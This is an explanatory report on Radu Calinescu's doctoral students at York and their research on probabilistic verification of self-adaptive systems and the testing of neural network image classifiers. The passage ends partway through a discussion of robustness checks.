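# Radu Calinescu's doctoral students and the York research on assured self-adaptive systems

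## Who are these researchers, and whom did Calinescu supervise?

Radu Calinescu is a professor of computer science at the University of York, in England. He leads a research team called Trustworthy Adaptive and Autonomous Systems and Processes, or TASP, which develops mathematical methods for checking that software-controlled machines still do what they should after changing their own behaviour. In *Radu Calinescu*, he describes the aim as making autonomous and AI-enabled systems "verifiably safe, resilient and responsible". He supervised the doctorates of three researchers who recur in this work, Simos Gerasimou, Colin Paterson and Gricel Vázquez. Three others, Xinwei Fang, Calum Imrie and Xingyu Zhao, had different supervisors and began working on the team's problems later.

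### What the team works on

A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its settings or structure to keep meeting its requirements. In *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Gerasimou (2016) used the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle with several sensors. During a mission, one of the sensors may fail or start taking measurements more slowly. The control software detects the change, works out which sensors to use and how fast to travel, and continues the mission.

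This makes the vehicle more useful but harder to assure. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and an explicit argument, that a system meets its requirements. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. For the underwater vehicle, the claim might be that it gathers enough measurements on every stretch of its route. The evidence then has to hold for whatever configuration the software has just selected, which engineers may never have tested in the water.

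Much of the team's evidence comes from Markov models, which describe a system as a set of states and the moves between them, each move having a probability or a rate. Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of failing in any given minute, and nobody can repair it under water. The model has two states, working and failed, and the probability that the sensor survives an hour is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. Real models have far more states and moves, so they need software to compute the probability of a stated behaviour, or its expected use of resources, by exact or numerical analysis. This is called probabilistic model checking.

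Paterson (2019), in *Observation-enhanced verification of operational processes*, explains what probabilities add to model checking. Conventional model checking is used to prove absolute statements, such as that a system will never fail, but few real systems can meet that standard. A probabilistic checker can instead establish that the chance of failure within a year is below 0.01. Engineers could also estimate this chance by simulating the system many times, but the estimate would have a margin of error, and narrowing it might take a very large number of runs. Paterson points out that the checker's guarantee applies to the model, and is invalid for the real system if the modelling assumptions are wrong. Much of the research by Calinescu's students addresses this problem by using observations of a running system to correct its model.

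Later work also involves deep neural networks, which are many-layered functions that get their numerical weights from training on data. The researchers mostly study networks that classify images. Robots use such networks to recognise what is in their camera images, so anyone who wants to assure a robot eventually has to deal with them.

### Calinescu's career and the funders

Calinescu studied computer science in Iași, Romania, and took a doctorate at Oxford on loop parallelisation, or splitting the repeated parts of a program across several processors. His thesis won a British Computer Society Distinguished Dissertation Award. By his own account, he worked from 1999 to 2005 for Sychron, an Oxford company that developed software for "autonomic" datacentres, meaning ones that largely manage themselves. His later interest in self-adaptation may have started there. He then returned to the University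 of Oxford, where he worked on CancerGrid, a computing project for cancer research, and then as a senior researcher on verification and software engineering in 2008 and 2009. According to the University of York's *Prof Radu Calinescu*, he was a lecturer at Aston University from 2009 to 2012 and a senior lecturer at York from 2012.

Much of the money for the early York doctorates came from defence. On the research page *Dr Radu Calinescu*, Calinescu lists 14 projects, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK government's defence laboratory, paid for six of them between 2012 and 2021. Four of the six match a doctoral thesis closely in both subject and dates:

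| Dstl project | Years | Matching doctoral student |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime quantitative verification of self-adaptive AI systems | 2012–2017 | Simos Gerasimou |
| Assured reinforcement learning | 2013–2018 | George Mason |
| Continual analysis of operational process dependability | 2014–2019 | Colin Paterson |
| Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2018–2021 | Joshua Riley |

Dstl contributed to the research as well as funding it. Gerasimou credits Alec Banks, the laboratory's technical partner on the project, with insights that "considerably improved" the thesis. Banks also co-authored *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* with Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, and four papers that came out of Riley's doctorate. The defence connection probably also explains some of the examples used in the research. The other two Dstl projects dealt with teams of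 unmanned vehicles and with evacuating civilians.

From 2018 a second source of funding became important, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which York ran with money from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. The University of Sheffield's *Dr Radu Calinescu* puts the programme at £12 million and describes Calinescu as the leader of its Safety of AI theme. It also lists him as the leader of a £3 million project on resilience within the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. Smaller grants came from Microsoft Research and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and the AI Standards Hub puts his total research funding at more than £25 million. The AAIP matters most to the question of whom Calinescu supervised, because it brought Zhao and Imrie to York and neither had been his student. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), still employs several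 of the researchers discussed here.

### The six researchers

| Researcher | Doctorate | Supervisor | Working relation to Calinescu | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simos Gerasimou | York, 2016 | Calinescu | Doctoral student, then colleague at York | Cyprus University of Technology, since August 2025 |
| Colin Paterson | York, 2019 | Calinescu | Doctoral student, then postdoctoral researcher and co-author | University of York |
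| Gricel Vázquez | York, 2024 | Calinescu and Javier Cámara | Doctoral student, then researcher on the resilience project | Researcher at the CfAA, York |
| Xinwei Fang | York, 2018 | Iain Bate | Member of the TASP team after the doctorate | Lecturer, University of York |
| Calum Imrie | Edinburgh, before joining York in 2021 | Outside York | Recruit to the AAIP, co-author | Research associate at the CfAA, York |
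| Xingyu Zhao | City, University of London | Bev Littlewood and Robin Bloomfield | Visiting fellow, then co-investigator | Professor, Wuhan University, since 2026 |

There is direct evidence that Calinescu supervised the three students. Gerasimou's thesis record lists Calinescu as the only supervisor, and Gerasimou writes in the acknowledgements that without Calinescu's support the thesis "would have never materialised". Paterson thanks Calinescu for four years of guidance as supervisor, and Gerasimou for always being available to talk through hard problems. So Gerasimou and Paterson already knew each other's work well while Paterson was still writing up.

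The record for Vázquez's thesis, *Scheduling of Missions with Constrained Tasks for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Vazquez Flores, 2024), lists Calinescu and Javier Cámara as supervisors. Calinescu's own list of students, which dates from early in the doctorate, names Wanli Chang as co-supervisor instead. The thesis record is later and more formal, and Vázquez published with Calinescu and Cámara from 2021 onwards, so Cámara is the right co-supervisor to name for the finished thesis. Cámara was a lecturer at York from 2018 to 2021 and now works at the University of Málaga.

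The record of Fang (2018), *Improving data quality for low-cost environmental sensors*, lists Iain Bate as the supervisor, and Fang thanks Bate for "supervision and guidance" without mentioning Calinescu. Of the six, Fang is the easiest to mistake for a doctoral student of Calinescu's, because the doctorate is from the same department at York and the team's web page, the University of York's *Trustworthy Adaptive and Autonomous Systems & Processes*, has Fang under the heading "Postgraduate Researchers". That heading must have covered people who already had doctorates, since Paterson is also under it, on a page with news from February 2021, nearly two years after Paterson's thesis. The European Union paid for Fang's research, which concerned how to calibrate cheap air-pollution sensors and spot readings that are plainly wrong.

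After the doctorate, Fang stayed at York as a research associate from 2018 to 2023 and then became a lecturer, according to the University of York's *Xinwei Fang*. Fang's stated interests still include sensor work, and range from extracting information from raw sensor data to checking autonomous systems while they run. Unreliable measurements are a problem in both areas.

In the University of York's *Staff Spotlight Dr Calum Imrie* (2026), Imrie describes a doctorate at Edinburgh centred on swarm robotics, the study of how groups of simple robots produce joint behaviour through local interactions. Side projects included AI-enabled mealworm farms. Imrie joined the AAIP in 2021, after the doctorate, and is now a research associate at the CfAA. Vázquez lists a 2024 paper that Imrie co-wrote with Calinescu, Vázquez and four others, on controlling autonomous systems that perceive through deep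 learning.

### Zhao and the COVE project

Zhao's link to York is a collaboration between institutions. According to Wuhan University's *Xingyu Zhao*, Zhao earned a doctorate in computer science at the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, under Bev Littlewood and Robin Bloomfield. Zhao describes the later steps in *News*. In January 2019, at the start of an AAIP fellowship, Zhao paid a "very first visit" to Calinescu's team. That December, Zhao became co-investigator on COVE (Continual Verification and Assurance of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty), a project with Calinescu and Gerasimou. Zhao gave a talk to the TASP team in February 2020, and in July a conference accepted what Zhao called a "first joint paper with our York friends". By January 2021 Zhao had moved to a research post at Liverpool.

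COVE ran from 2019 to 2021 with Calinescu as principal investigator. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, funded it through the ORCA Hub, a UK research consortium for offshore robotics. The TASP team had already used the name "COVE" for a method of learning probabilistic models that it published in 2014, five years before Zhao's first visit. Zhao's contribution was to the 2019–2021 project.

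Zhao brought to COVE a training in statistical reliability from another school. The title of the February 2020 talk, on robust Bayesian estimators for the probabilities in Markov models, shows how that training was useful to the York team, whose model checker requires probabilities that have to be estimated from limited data. Zhao and the York team probably influenced each other after that, but it would be wrong to describe Zhao as a product of the York group.

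### Where the six work now

Older web pages are out of date, especially about Gerasimou. The University of York lists Gerasimou as a research associate in 2016, a lecturer in 2019 and a senior lecturer in 2023, with no end date for the last post. But Cyprus University of Technology's *Gerasimou, Simos* gives a recruitment date of 1 August 2025. Gerasimou had already worked there as a research associate in 2011 and 2012, before the doctorate. Zhao joined Wuhan University full-time in 2026 as a professor of safe AI and keeps an honorary post at the University of Warwick.

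The other four are at York. Vázquez worked on Calinescu's resilience project from October 2023 and moved in September 2024 to AI4Work, a European project on trustworthy AI and robotics in the workplace that is also listed among Gerasimou's projects. Vázquez gives the job title as research associate at the CfAA, while the University of York's *Gricel Nidteja Vazquez Flores* lists it as research fellow. Paterson stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher after the thesis, and *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, lists Paterson's affiliation as York. So two of Calinescu's three students in this group remain at the university, as do two colleagues who were never his students.

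### The other students and the second generation

The three are a small part of a larger group. Calinescu's list from around 2020 has 19 doctoral students, seven of them finished and twelve still in progress. Rafiq, one of the early students, worked on keeping Markov models up to date from observations in *Online Markov Chain Learning for Quality of Service Engineering in Adaptive Computer Systems* (2015). Daniel Kudenko was second supervisor for Mason's *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (2018), and Calinescu alone supervised Alasmari's *Probabilistic Model Checking Techniques for the Verification and Synthesis of Software Systems* (2021). Gabriel Costa Silva, Martyn Ellison and Matthew Windsor had also finished by the time of the list.

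Calinescu's former students co-supervised four of the twelve students then in progress. Gerasimou co-supervised Ioannis Stefanakos and Khaled Aldheeif, and Paterson co-supervised Joshua Riley and Misael Alpizar Santana. Finished theses confirm two of these pairings. Calinescu and Gerasimou supervised Stefanakos's *Software analysis and refactoring using probabilistic modelling and performance antipatterns* (2021), and Calinescu and Paterson supervised Riley's *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (2023). Riley also thanks Kudenko for supervision early in the project, so there was some continuity of people as well as funding between Mason's topic and Riley's. Stefanakos went on to the CfAA and worked on a robotic system to help with triage in a hospital emergency department, according to the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2025).

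Gerasimou also built up a separate group of students. Gerasimou lists six on the University of York's *Supervision* page, of whom only Stefanakos is also on Calinescu's list. One of the others, Daniel Bethell, started in 2022 and studies how a learning system can explore without doing harm. Bethell wrote *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026) with Gerasimou, Calinescu and Imrie. Calinescu had been Gerasimou's supervisor, and Imrie came to York from swarm robotics.

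## What verification methods did the group develop?

Most of the group's methods build on runtime quantitative verification (RQV), which repeats probabilistic model checking while a system runs and uses the results to choose its next configuration. The idea is older than the York doctorates. Gerasimou traces it to two papers, one by Calinescu and Marta Kwiatkowska and the other by a group in Milan. Researchers from both teams then set out the approach together in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012).

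Engineers can only prove that software meets its requirements by making assumptions about its environment. If the environment changes, the proof no longer applies. Engineers usually respond by taking the software back into development, but the group argues that systems that have to keep running need to repeat the proof themselves.

The article's example is a medical-assistance system that analyses a patient's data and may then change the patient's drugs or raise an alarm. One requirement is that the probability of an analysis leading to a failed alarm is at most 0.005. A failed alarm occurs if the analysis works, the result calls for an alarm (12% of cases) and the alarm service then fails. With failure rates of 0.15% for the analysis and 4% for the alarm, the probability is 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04, or about 0.0048, so the system complies. If the alarm's failure rate rises even slightly, to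 4.2%, the probability is about 0.00503 and the system violates the requirement.

The system can sometimes detect this before any alarm triggered by an analysis has failed. Patients can also request alarms themselves, and if enough of those fail, the updated model will show that alarms triggered by an analysis have become too unreliable as well. The system can then switch to another provider's alarm service.

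In general, the software goes through six steps:

1. Monitor the system and its surroundings, for example by recording which service calls fail.
2. Update the probabilities or rates in the Markov model.
3. Check each requirement on the updated model, for each possible configuration.
4. Discard the configurations that violate a requirement.
5. Pick the best of the rest, using a formula that scores them (a utility function).
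6. Reconfigure the system.

### The underwater vehicle

In Gerasimou's thesis, the underwater vehicle has to take at least 300 accurate measurements for every 100 metres it travels, and its sensors may use at most 400 joules over that distance. The chance of an accurate measurement in the first second must also be at least 95%. The software can change the vehicle's speed, up to 5 m/s, and switch each sensor on or off.

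A sensor is less accurate when the vehicle moves faster. The probability that a measurement is accurate is 1 − α × speed, where α depends on the sensor. If α is 0.1, the probability is 0.7 at 3 m/s and 0.8 at 2 m/s. A slower vehicle also has more time to take measurements on each stretch. With the weights in one of Gerasimou's examples, the utility function is speed + 200/E, where E is the energy the sensors use per 100 metres.

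Suppose the vehicle has two sensors. The first takes 5 measurements per second and uses 0.4 joules per measurement, and the second takes 9 per second and uses 0.11 joules per measurement. The measurement rates are from the thesis, but α and the energy figures are illustrative. The calculation leaves out the time and energy sensors need to start up and prepare for the next measurement.

| Sensors on | Speed | Accurate measurements per 100 m | Energy per 100 m | Utility |
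|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 m/s | 327 | 100 J | 5 |
| Second only | 3 m/s | 210 | 33 J | 9 |
| Second only | 2 m/s | 360 | 50 J | 6 |

The configuration in the middle row has the highest utility, but the software has to discard it because it gives fewer than 300 accurate measurements. The software then selects the slower of the other two.

Gerasimou tested the method in a simulator built on MOOS-IvP, a software platform that also runs on real marine vehicles. In one simulated mission with three sensors, the third sensor slowed to half its normal rate, so the vehicle switched it off and turned on the second. When the second slowed too, the vehicle continued with only the first and cut its speed considerably. It tested the switched-off sensors from time to time, though it did not always detect a recovery immediately. The software re-evaluated the configuration every five seconds. Gerasimou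 excludes systems that need to do this several times a second, because RQV would be too slow.

### Reducing the cost of verification

RQV is slow partly because the models grow quickly. Each sensor's model has 5 states, so a joint model of n sensors has 5<sup>n</sup>, or 25 states for two sensors and 15,625 for six. The number of configurations to check may also be huge. With speeds and sensor rates given to two decimal places, Gerasimou puts the search space at about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> configurations for three sensors and 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> for six.

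The thesis first applies three standard techniques from other areas of software engineering. Caching stores recent verification results in case the same conditions return. Lookahead uses idle processor time to check conditions close to the current ones before they arise. Nearly-optimal reconfiguration stops searching when it finds a configuration that meets the requirements and has a utility close to the best seen so far.

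In the three-sensor simulations, caching, caching with lookahead, and caching with nearly-optimal reconfiguration needed only 5.2–7.6% as many checks as standard RQV when the sensor rates normally varied by no more than 2%. With variation of up to 10%, caching alone needed 34.4% as many. Adding lookahead reduced this to 17.6%, but only when the cache could hold a million results. These counts leave out the checks that lookahead makes in idle time, so lookahead speeds up the response but doesn't reduce the total work. Caching with nearly-optimal reconfiguration needed 19–23% as many checks, and the configurations it chose were on average 28% worse than the best ones.

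All three techniques reduce the number of checks but don't make each check easier, so they help little with very large search spaces. EvoChecker, the thesis's next method, searches such spaces with an evolutionary algorithm. An engineer writes a template, a Markov model with some choices left open, such as which provider to use for a service. The algorithm starts with random configurations, runs the model checker on each, and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones.

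Gerasimou tried EvoChecker on a foreign-exchange trading system. With six services and four providers for each, the system had about 2 × 10<sup>65</sup> configurations. One version of EvoChecker offers a human operator a range of trade-offs between reliability, speed and cost. It made 10,000 checks per search and found clearly better trade-offs than a random search did. But at 0.17 seconds each, the checks would take 28 minutes if they ran one after another, which is too long for an emergency.

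The other version works without an operator and can start from configurations that worked well after earlier changes. Even without using these, it found a suitable configuration after a simulated disruption to about half the providers in a smaller version of the trading system. The disruption had reduced reliability to 72%, and the new configuration raised it to about 98.5%, just above the required 98%, though at a higher cost. For the underwater vehicle, Gerasimou left only two sensors active so that he could compare the method with an exhaustive search. EvoChecker's configurations cost less than 9% more than the best ones, and the exhaustive search needed about 100 times as much time and memory.

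DECIDE keeps the models small by dividing the work between the parts of a distributed system. For three vehicles with two sensors each, a central controller would need a joint model of 15,625 states, while each vehicle's own model has only 25. Each vehicle uses RQV to work out what it could contribute to the mission and sends the others a summary. The vehicles then agree on their shares, and each adapts on its own to deliver its share. They need to renegotiate only after a major change, such as the loss of a vehicle. In simulations, DECIDE's overheads were several orders of magnitude lower than those of central control.

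### Working out formulas in advance

Another way to save time is to do most of the work before the system starts. Parametric model checking does this by deriving formulas from a Markov model, so the running system only has to insert the latest values. In the medical alarm example, if x is the failure rate of the alarm and y that of the analysis, the probability of a failed alarm after an analysis is (1 − y) × 0.12 × x.

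Deriving the formula can be very hard when a model has complex behaviour and more than a few unknown parameters. Fang, Calinescu, Gerasimou and Faisal Alhwikem developed fast parametric model checking (fPMC) for such cases. It splits the model into fragments, analyses them separately and combines the results. For example, one fragment might describe a service that succeeds with probability p, retries with probability r and otherwise gives up. Its overall chance of success is p/(1 − r), so a single step with that probability can replace the loop. Fang and colleagues used fPMC to analyse three systems from the research literature that were difficult for existing tools.

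But formulas are not available for every kind of requirement. Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) report in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* that parametric model checking could not yet handle properties of continuous-time models over a limited period. The underwater vehicle's requirements are all of this kind, since they concern the first second of operation or the time it takes to travel 100 metres. So Gerasimou's techniques and fPMC are useful for different systems.

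### What if the model is wrong?

The main objection to all these methods is Paterson's caveat that the guarantee fails if the model is wrong. Gerasimou accepts that an inaccurate model can lead to incorrect decisions, but treats the problem as outside the scope of the thesis. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a model can be inaccurate simply because engineers have too little data to estimate its parameters. Paterson's thesis responds to the objection with two methods, OMNI and FACT.

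OMNI corrects how a model represents time. In a simple continuous-time Markov model, each activity has a single rate, so it can finish at any moment and is most likely to finish straight away. Real activities often don't follow this pattern. Suppose a web service always takes between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. A model with the correct average of one second gives it a 39% chance of finishing within half a second, when the true chance is zero. Replacing the single stage with ten shorter ones that have the same total average lowers the model's estimate to 3%. OMNI uses logs of how long activities actually took to make this kind of refinement. The extra stages make the model larger, so OMNI only refines the parts that affect the property being checked.

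Paterson and Calinescu compared predictions from the original and refined models with the observed behaviour of two systems. Refinement reduced prediction errors by 84–90% for a system built from public web services and by 95–97% for a university's IT support process. This is good evidence that simple timing models can be badly wrong and that logs can correct much of the error. The correction depends on the system continuing to behave as it did when it produced the logs.

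FACT, a tool that Paterson developed with Calinescu and Kenneth Johnson, accounts for limited data by reporting a confidence interval for each property instead of a single number. It uses observations to calculate intervals for the unknown probabilities, derives a formula for the property, and finds the formula's lowest and highest values within those intervals.

In the medical alarm example, suppose engineers estimated the 4% failure rate from 4 failures in 100 calls. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is then about 1.1% to 9.9%. If the analysis service's failure rate is known exactly, the probability of a failed alarm after an analysis is between about 0.0013 and 0.012. The single estimate of 0.0048 is below the limit of 0.005, but 100 calls are far too few to show that the system meets the limit. Even 400 failures in 10,000 calls would give an interval of about 0.0043 to 0.0053,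 which still extends above it.

Alasmari and colleagues extended this work with VERACITY, which uses such intervals to decide which components engineers should test more. None of these methods can help much if the model's structure is wrong, for example because it leaves out a type of failure nobody anticipated.

### Turning results into an assurance case

ENTRUST connects runtime quantitative verification (RQV) to an assurance case. Before the system starts, engineers build models of the software that controls the adaptation and verify them with a conventional model checker. They use the results to fill in part of the assurance case, which follows a standard pattern. The rest depends on which configuration the system chooses, so ENTRUST fills it in at runtime with the verification results for the current configuration and updates them when the system adapts.

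Gerasimou applied ENTRUST to the underwater vehicle and the trading system, and found the overheads acceptable for small and medium-sized systems. The argument still rests partly on claims about the tools, including the claim that the verification engine and the program that executes the controller's models do not introduce errors.

ENTRUST also involved a wider collaboration than the other methods in the thesis. Tim Kelly and Ibrahim Habli, of York, helped develop the argument pattern. Danny Weyns and Usman Iftikhar, of Linnaeus University in Sweden, built the program that runs the controller.

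### Planning robot missions

Vázquez's KANOA uses verification to plan tasks for teams of robots. Some tasks must happen in a certain order, and others need more than one robot. KANOA first uses a logic solver to allocate tasks to robots, and then a probabilistic model checker to schedule them. Vázquez, Calinescu and Cámara illustrated it with a robot team that maintains a hospital. Splitting the problem makes each part smaller, but a poor allocation limits how good the schedule can be.

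### Verifying several models together

The group's recent work concerns systems that a single kind of Markov model cannot describe well. Its ULTIMATE framework verifies several models that depend on one another. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder, supports ULTIMATE through a £59 million programme that aims to have AI agents model and verify critical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists Calinescu as project leader and Gerasimou, Sinem Getir Yaman and Vázquez as the team. The project is one of 22 on the programme's mathematical foundations, and ARIA still marks it as active.

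Calinescu and colleagues use the example of a robotic arm that helps a person with restricted mobility to put on a coat. They describe it with four models:

- The first gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds, so it needs continuous time.
- The second describes how accurately a neural network recognises whether the person is all right.
- The third describes a controller that chooses between a fast network and a slower, more accurate one.
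- The fourth describes the dressing itself, in which the robot has to choose between dressing quickly and slowly without knowing the person's true state.

The dressing model needs results from the first two models. The second and third depend on each other, because the choice of network affects the accuracy of the monitoring and the controller bases its choice on that accuracy, so there is no obvious model to start with.

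ULTIMATE maps these dependencies and groups models that depend on one another in a circle. It then analyses the groups in order, so that each has the results it needs from earlier ones. Within a circle, it uses parametric model checking to obtain equations and solves them together. A simpler case is a motion sensor that works better in bright light, connected to lamps that brighten when it detects something. Suppose the sensor's detection probability is d = 0.5 + 0.4h, where h is the probability that the light is bright, and h = 0.5d. The only values that satisfy both equations are d = 0.625 and h = 0.3125.

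If ULTIMATE cannot obtain formulas, it searches numerically for values that make the models agree as closely as possible. It had to do this for one of the paper's five case studies, which combined the foreign-exchange system with a model of a hard disk's power management. The paper includes a proof that the algorithm returns the correct result, but the proof assumes that the solver finds the relevant solution to the equations, which a numerical search may only approximate.

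The sample properties in the case studies took between 0.03 and 3.1 seconds to verify on a laptop, but the systems were fairly small. The results for the mobile robot fleet, for example, are for two robots. The work appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026 under a new title, *Verification of Multi Model Stochastic Systems* (2026).

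## How did members of the group come to test and verify neural networks?

The group's earlier methods start from a Markov model, which engineers write themselves and can correct using observations. A trained neural network has no such description. Training produces thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them which situations the network distinguishes or where it will go wrong. Researchers who wanted to assure robots that rely on such networks therefore had to find other kinds of evidence.

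Three of the six researchers began working on testing and verifying neural networks from about 2019. Gerasimou adapted software testing to the networks with Hasan Ferit Eniser and Alper Sen of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. Paterson worked with Calinescu and others on checking image classifiers and arguing that they are safe. Zhao, by then at Liverpool, estimated how often a classifier would fail in use. Calinescu co-wrote Paterson's main papers in this area, but not Gerasimou's or Zhao's.

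### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests have run. Safety standards rely on it. For example, ISO 26262, the standard for cars, recommends more demanding kinds of coverage for components whose failure poses a greater risk.

Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because the program does much the same arithmetic for every image. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) notes that even LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, has more than 60,000 adjustable parameters. Testers also have no specification to test against, because nobody can define a speed-limit sign in terms of pixels. That is why engineers train a network on examples.

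In 2017 a tool called DeepXplore introduced a substitute, neuron coverage. A neuron is a unit in the network that combines numbers from the layer before it and outputs a single number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If a test set activates 80 of 100 neurons, its coverage is 80%. Gerasimou's two testing methods also use neuron activations, but they are designed to identify which neurons matter.

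### DeepFault

The first method is based on a debugging technique, in which a programmer suspects a line of code if it runs in most of the failed tests and few of the successful ones. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies the same reasoning to neurons. It counts how often each neuron was active and inactive when the network answered correctly, and how often when it answered wrongly. A formula turns these four counts into a suspiciousness score.

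Suppose a network gets 80 test images right and 20 wrong, and a neuron is active for 20 of the images it got right and 15 of those it got wrong. The neuron's activation rates are then 25% and 75%. Tarantula, one of the three formulas in the paper, divides the second rate by the sum of the two, which gives a score of 0.75. A neuron with equal rates scores 0.5.

DeepFault then takes images that the network classifies correctly and alters them slightly to increase the activation of the most suspicious neurons. The researchers tested it on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and cars). Three MNIST networks classified between 13% and 40% of the altered images correctly when DeepFault targeted ten suspicious neurons, compared with between 75% and 87% when the researchers picked the ten neurons at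 random.

The results for CIFAR-10 were more mixed. With Tarantula and ten neurons, accuracy fell to 20% on one network but only to about 60% on another. A different formula, D*, did no better than random selection. It also located most of the suspicious neurons in different layers than Tarantula did.

The experiments support the claim that increasing the suspicious neurons' activation causes mistakes. Eniser and colleagues go further and conclude that these neurons are insufficiently trained, but they did not test whether retraining them would repair the network. Other researchers have since built tools for locating faults in neural networks, including DeepLocalize and DeepFD, and *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites DeepFault alongside them.

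### DeepImportance

The second method, DeepImportance, measures how thorough a test set is. Gerasimou, Eniser and Sen developed it with Alper Cakan, also of Boğaziçi. It works in three steps:

1. Find the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions. The method starts from the score the network gives its answer and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each neuron's activation and the weight of its connection. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a score, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the credit. Neurons with the most credit over many images count as important.
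2. Group each important neuron's activations on the training images into clusters. A neuron might usually be either near 0 or near 5, for example, which gives two clusters. An algorithm chooses the number of clusters for each neuron.
3. Count the combinations of clusters that the test set reaches. Three neurons with 2, 3 and 2 clusters have 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. If the test images reach 9 of them, coverage is 75%.

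The score has no natural pass mark because it depends heavily on how many neurons the tester selects. The number of combinations grows rapidly as neurons are added. For one MNIST network, the standard test set covered 58.8% of the combinations with six neurons but only 13.5% with ten. With twelve neurons there can be as many as 69,984 combinations, in which case the 10,000 MNIST test images could cover at most about 14% of them.

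Gerasimou and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of images from a car's windscreen camera, which a network called Dave-2 uses to predict the steering angle. They added altered copies of the images to each test set, changing either the pixels that mattered most to the decision or the same number of random pixels. For Dave-2, with six neurons, coverage rose from 19.1% to 28.5% when the important pixels were changed and to 26.0% when random ones were. The measure therefore responds more to meaningful changes, but most of the increase also occurred with random ones.

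They also tried adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. On the largest MNIST network, adding these raised coverage from 47.0% to between 49.8% and 51.6%. Adding noisy images, which the networks still mostly classified correctly, raised it to 48.1%. They took this difference as evidence that the measure can detect faults.

### Does coverage find faults?

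Other researchers already doubted such evidence. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier methods had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage had contributed little.

The best-known criticism of neuron coverage came in 2020, the same year as DeepImportance. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, using the same three image collections as Gerasimou and colleagues. They altered standard attack algorithms to also increase neuron coverage, and checked whether suites with higher coverage exposed more mistakes. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. But the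 study used plain neuron coverage, which counts every neuron equally, so it doesn't show that DeepImportance has the same problem.

A later study bears more directly on DeepImportance's evidence. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out that most coverage measures had been validated on adversarial examples, which are mostly unrealistic. They used natural images instead, with four datasets and five networks. They counted each group of similar mistakes as one fault, since a hundred misread images may have the same cause. Coverage did not correlate with the number of faults. The diversity of the images' visual features was a simpler measure and did better, and testers can calculate it without running the network under test.

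Supporters of coverage responded by designing better measures. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted that existing measures correlate poorly with the quality of a test set and proposed NLC, which is based on how the activations in each layer vary together. It became a leading measure, but in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) showed that adding tests can reduce the score. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger test set is no worse. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. DeepImportance avoids this problem because it counts combinations, and a new test can't remove a combination that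 an earlier one reached.

The latest evidence concerns language models, which have far more neurons than the image classifiers of 2020. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested older and newer coverage measures on five such models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage was a better indicator of the test set's diversity, rising with it in most configurations. Using coverage to guide the search for new adversarial inputs increased the yield by less than 5%.

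Coverage therefore seems useful for noticing that a test set is too narrow, but a high score is weak evidence that a network is safe. DeepImportance would need to be tested on natural faults before it could count as an exception. *Neuron importance-aware coverage analysis for deep neural network testing*, published in 2024, returned to the tool's idea of focusing on important neurons.

### Checking classifiers against haze and blur

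Paterson asked what evidence engineers need at each stage of building a learned component. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) surveyed the available methods in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. Rob Ashmore worked at Dstl, the defence laboratory that had funded Paterson's doctorate. The survey divides the work into managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. For each stage, it describes what engineers should aim for, which methods help and which problems remain unsolved. One aim is that verification should be relevant to the context in which the system will operate.

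Much of the research on verifying networks did not meet this aim. It checked whether a network's answer to an image stayed the same when its pixels each changed by no more than a tiny amount. This is a good way to look for deliberate attacks, but fog changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, and a driver would still recognise the sign.

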